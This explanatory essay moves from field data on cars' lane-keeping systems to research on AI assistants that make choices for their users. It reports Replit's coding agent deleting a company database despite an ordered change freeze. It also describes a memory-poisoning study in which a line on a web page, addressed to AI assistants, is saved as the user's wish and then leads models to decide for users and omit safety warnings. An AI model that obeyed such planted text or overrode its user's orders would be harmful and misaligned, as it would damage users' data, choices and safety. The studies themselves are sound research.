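Drivers can make the car's task easier by signalling more. In a field test by LeBlanc, Sayer and colleagues, lane changes without a signal fell by 43% on freeways and ramps and by 24% on surface roads. This probably helps other road users too, but a researcher quoted by ITS International warned that people may reject a system they regard as a "turn-signal nanny".

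Many drivers at first kept their cars' lane systems switched off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organization, inspected cars brought in for service. Its *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* reports that only 51% of 983 vehicles had their lane systems switched on. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), the figure was 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles, and 76% were set to steer as well as warn.

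The increase doesn't show how much more drivers liked the correction. Newer cars often vibrate instead of beeping, which people find less annoying, but many also hide the off switch in a settings menu. IIHS researchers attribute the increase to both changes. In Europe, the regulation requires the system to turn back on every time the car starts, and any off switch must require at least two deliberate actions. A European driver who objects to the system but finds it too much trouble to disable on every trip would count as a user.

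Lane departure warning has a modest safety benefit. IIHS found that vehicles with it had 11% fewer crashes of the relevant kinds, and 21% fewer with injuries. The benefit might have been larger if more drivers had left the warnings on. IIHS also examined 631 crashes in which a car had drifted out of its lane and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated. A warning does little to help such a driver, so the car has good reason to steer without waiting for a response.

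A correction can also succeed and leave nothing to record, because the accident it prevents doesn't happen. *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation* (Nodine, Lam and colleagues, 2011) reports on 108 people who drove 213,000 miles in Michigan in cars that gave warnings. Drifts to the left, which can lead to head-on collisions, fell by 46% with the system on. Seventy-eight of the drivers said they would like it in their own car.

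Analysts watched videos of almost 17,000 alerts. They counted a drift warning as false if the car had not crossed a lane boundary, so a warning to someone who crossed on purpose to give a cyclist room would have counted as correct. One driver said afterwards that he had become hesitant to give cyclists and pedestrians as much room as usual, because he didn't want to set off a warning.

His new habit produced no alerts for the analysts to review. Drivers in the United States usually pass cyclists by moving left, so the habit may have contributed slightly to the fall in leftward drifts. One driver in 108 is weak evidence of how often this happens, and most of the changes that people reported were good, such as paying more attention. But the researchers learned of this case only because they asked people whether their driving had changed.

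### Assistants that choose for their users

Chatbots built on language models can steer people in conversation. To look for signs of this in real use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They could seldom tell someone's values from a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. For example, a conversation has the potential to distort actions if the user hands personal decisions over to the assistant. A language model rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within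 one severity level of a human's.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. There were also signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had acted against their values in 0.018%, or about 270 in 1.5 million. Many of the users who acted against their values had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with some saying "it wasn't me".

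Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower limit, because they could count regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Most of the users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them. Users rarely challenged the assistant's moral verdicts. In separate feedback data, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than usual. A company that judged its assistant by this approval could encourage the problem.

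However, not all of these users were steered. Most had asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and the researchers don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Someone who wants help with a message, sends it and is happy with it may have lost nothing, but in the records that person can look just like someone whom the assistant has talked out of their own view.

Public incident reports are more likely to cover cases in which people objected. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 failures of deployed agents from two databases of publicly reported incidents. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database even though the founder had ordered a freeze on changes. He knew what he had ordered and could see that the data was gone. An agent that gradually changed what its user wanted would be much less likely to be reported. Wang and colleagues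 also found that reports rarely give consistent details of what an agent could do without approval, which makes it hard to tell whether a user had a chance to refuse.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, directly observed people using an agent, in a study that falls between real use and a test. Twenty participants each did 20 tasks on real websites with the agent's help. The participants chose half of the tasks. They could pause the agent or take over, and afterwards they explained why they had done so.

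Some people stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or got stuck, and others because it had gone against a preference they hadn't mentioned. A person might ask for toothpaste, for example, and name a brand only after seeing the agent choose a different one. An agent would misread this objection if it treated it as a change of mind, or if it took the original request as a full account of what the person wanted.

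Participants also differed in how closely they supervised. A "hands-off" group rarely intervened, which could mean that they were satisfied or that they weren't looking. Guo and colleagues left this group out when they trained models to predict when a user would step in. Agents that used the predictions received usefulness ratings 36.8% higher than agents that didn't. But the models don't predict whether an error or a preference will cause the user to intervene.

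Tests with invented users avoid some of this uncertainty, because the designers decide what each user wants. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used language models to write users' messages and grade the replies of 25 assistants. In one set of tests, the user asks the assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. The assistant scores well if it leaves the decision to the user. Assistants consistently did so in early versions, so the researchers made the tests harder by adding arguments for deciding on the user's behalf, such as that the user was under stress.

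Another set resembles the case of the tomato cook. The user states an unusual value, such as caring about palindromes, and must give up something conventional, such as money, to act on it. The assistant can help the user act on that value or steer them toward the money. Support for users' agency was low to moderate across all the assistants. Anthropic's models supported it most overall but did worst at respecting these unusual values.

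A separate set of conversations tests whether assistants correct false information, so the benchmark covers both mistakes and preferences, but separately. The user with the unusual value states it, so the assistant never has to work out whether a strange choice comes from a value or a false belief. The researchers describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool rather than an objective measure of agency.

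An assistant can also act on a preference that its user never had. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models that keep notes about their users. The models summarized a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro, saved this line every time as the user's own wish for very short answers without warnings.

The models then answered questions that depend on a person's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With neutral notes, these two models never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With the planted preference, they picked one without explaining it in 80% and 95% of answers, respectively. A third model did so in 38%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never did. When the notes contained only the user's stated preference for short, simple answers, the rates for the five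 models ranged from 3% to 38%. The models often treated a wish for a short answer as if it were a wish for someone else to decide.

Cahyono reduced the problem by having the models list what the user needed to know before consulting their notes about the user. In a version of the test where the user also asked for a simple answer, this cut the share of answers that decided for the user from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 35% to 5% for Gemini.

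The planted preference also removed safety warnings. When a user whose notes mentioned an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini replied only "Under an eave or awning" and left out the danger of carbon monoxide. Almost all such omissions came with no sign that anything was missing, so users had no reason to object and the omissions would not appear in a log of complaints.
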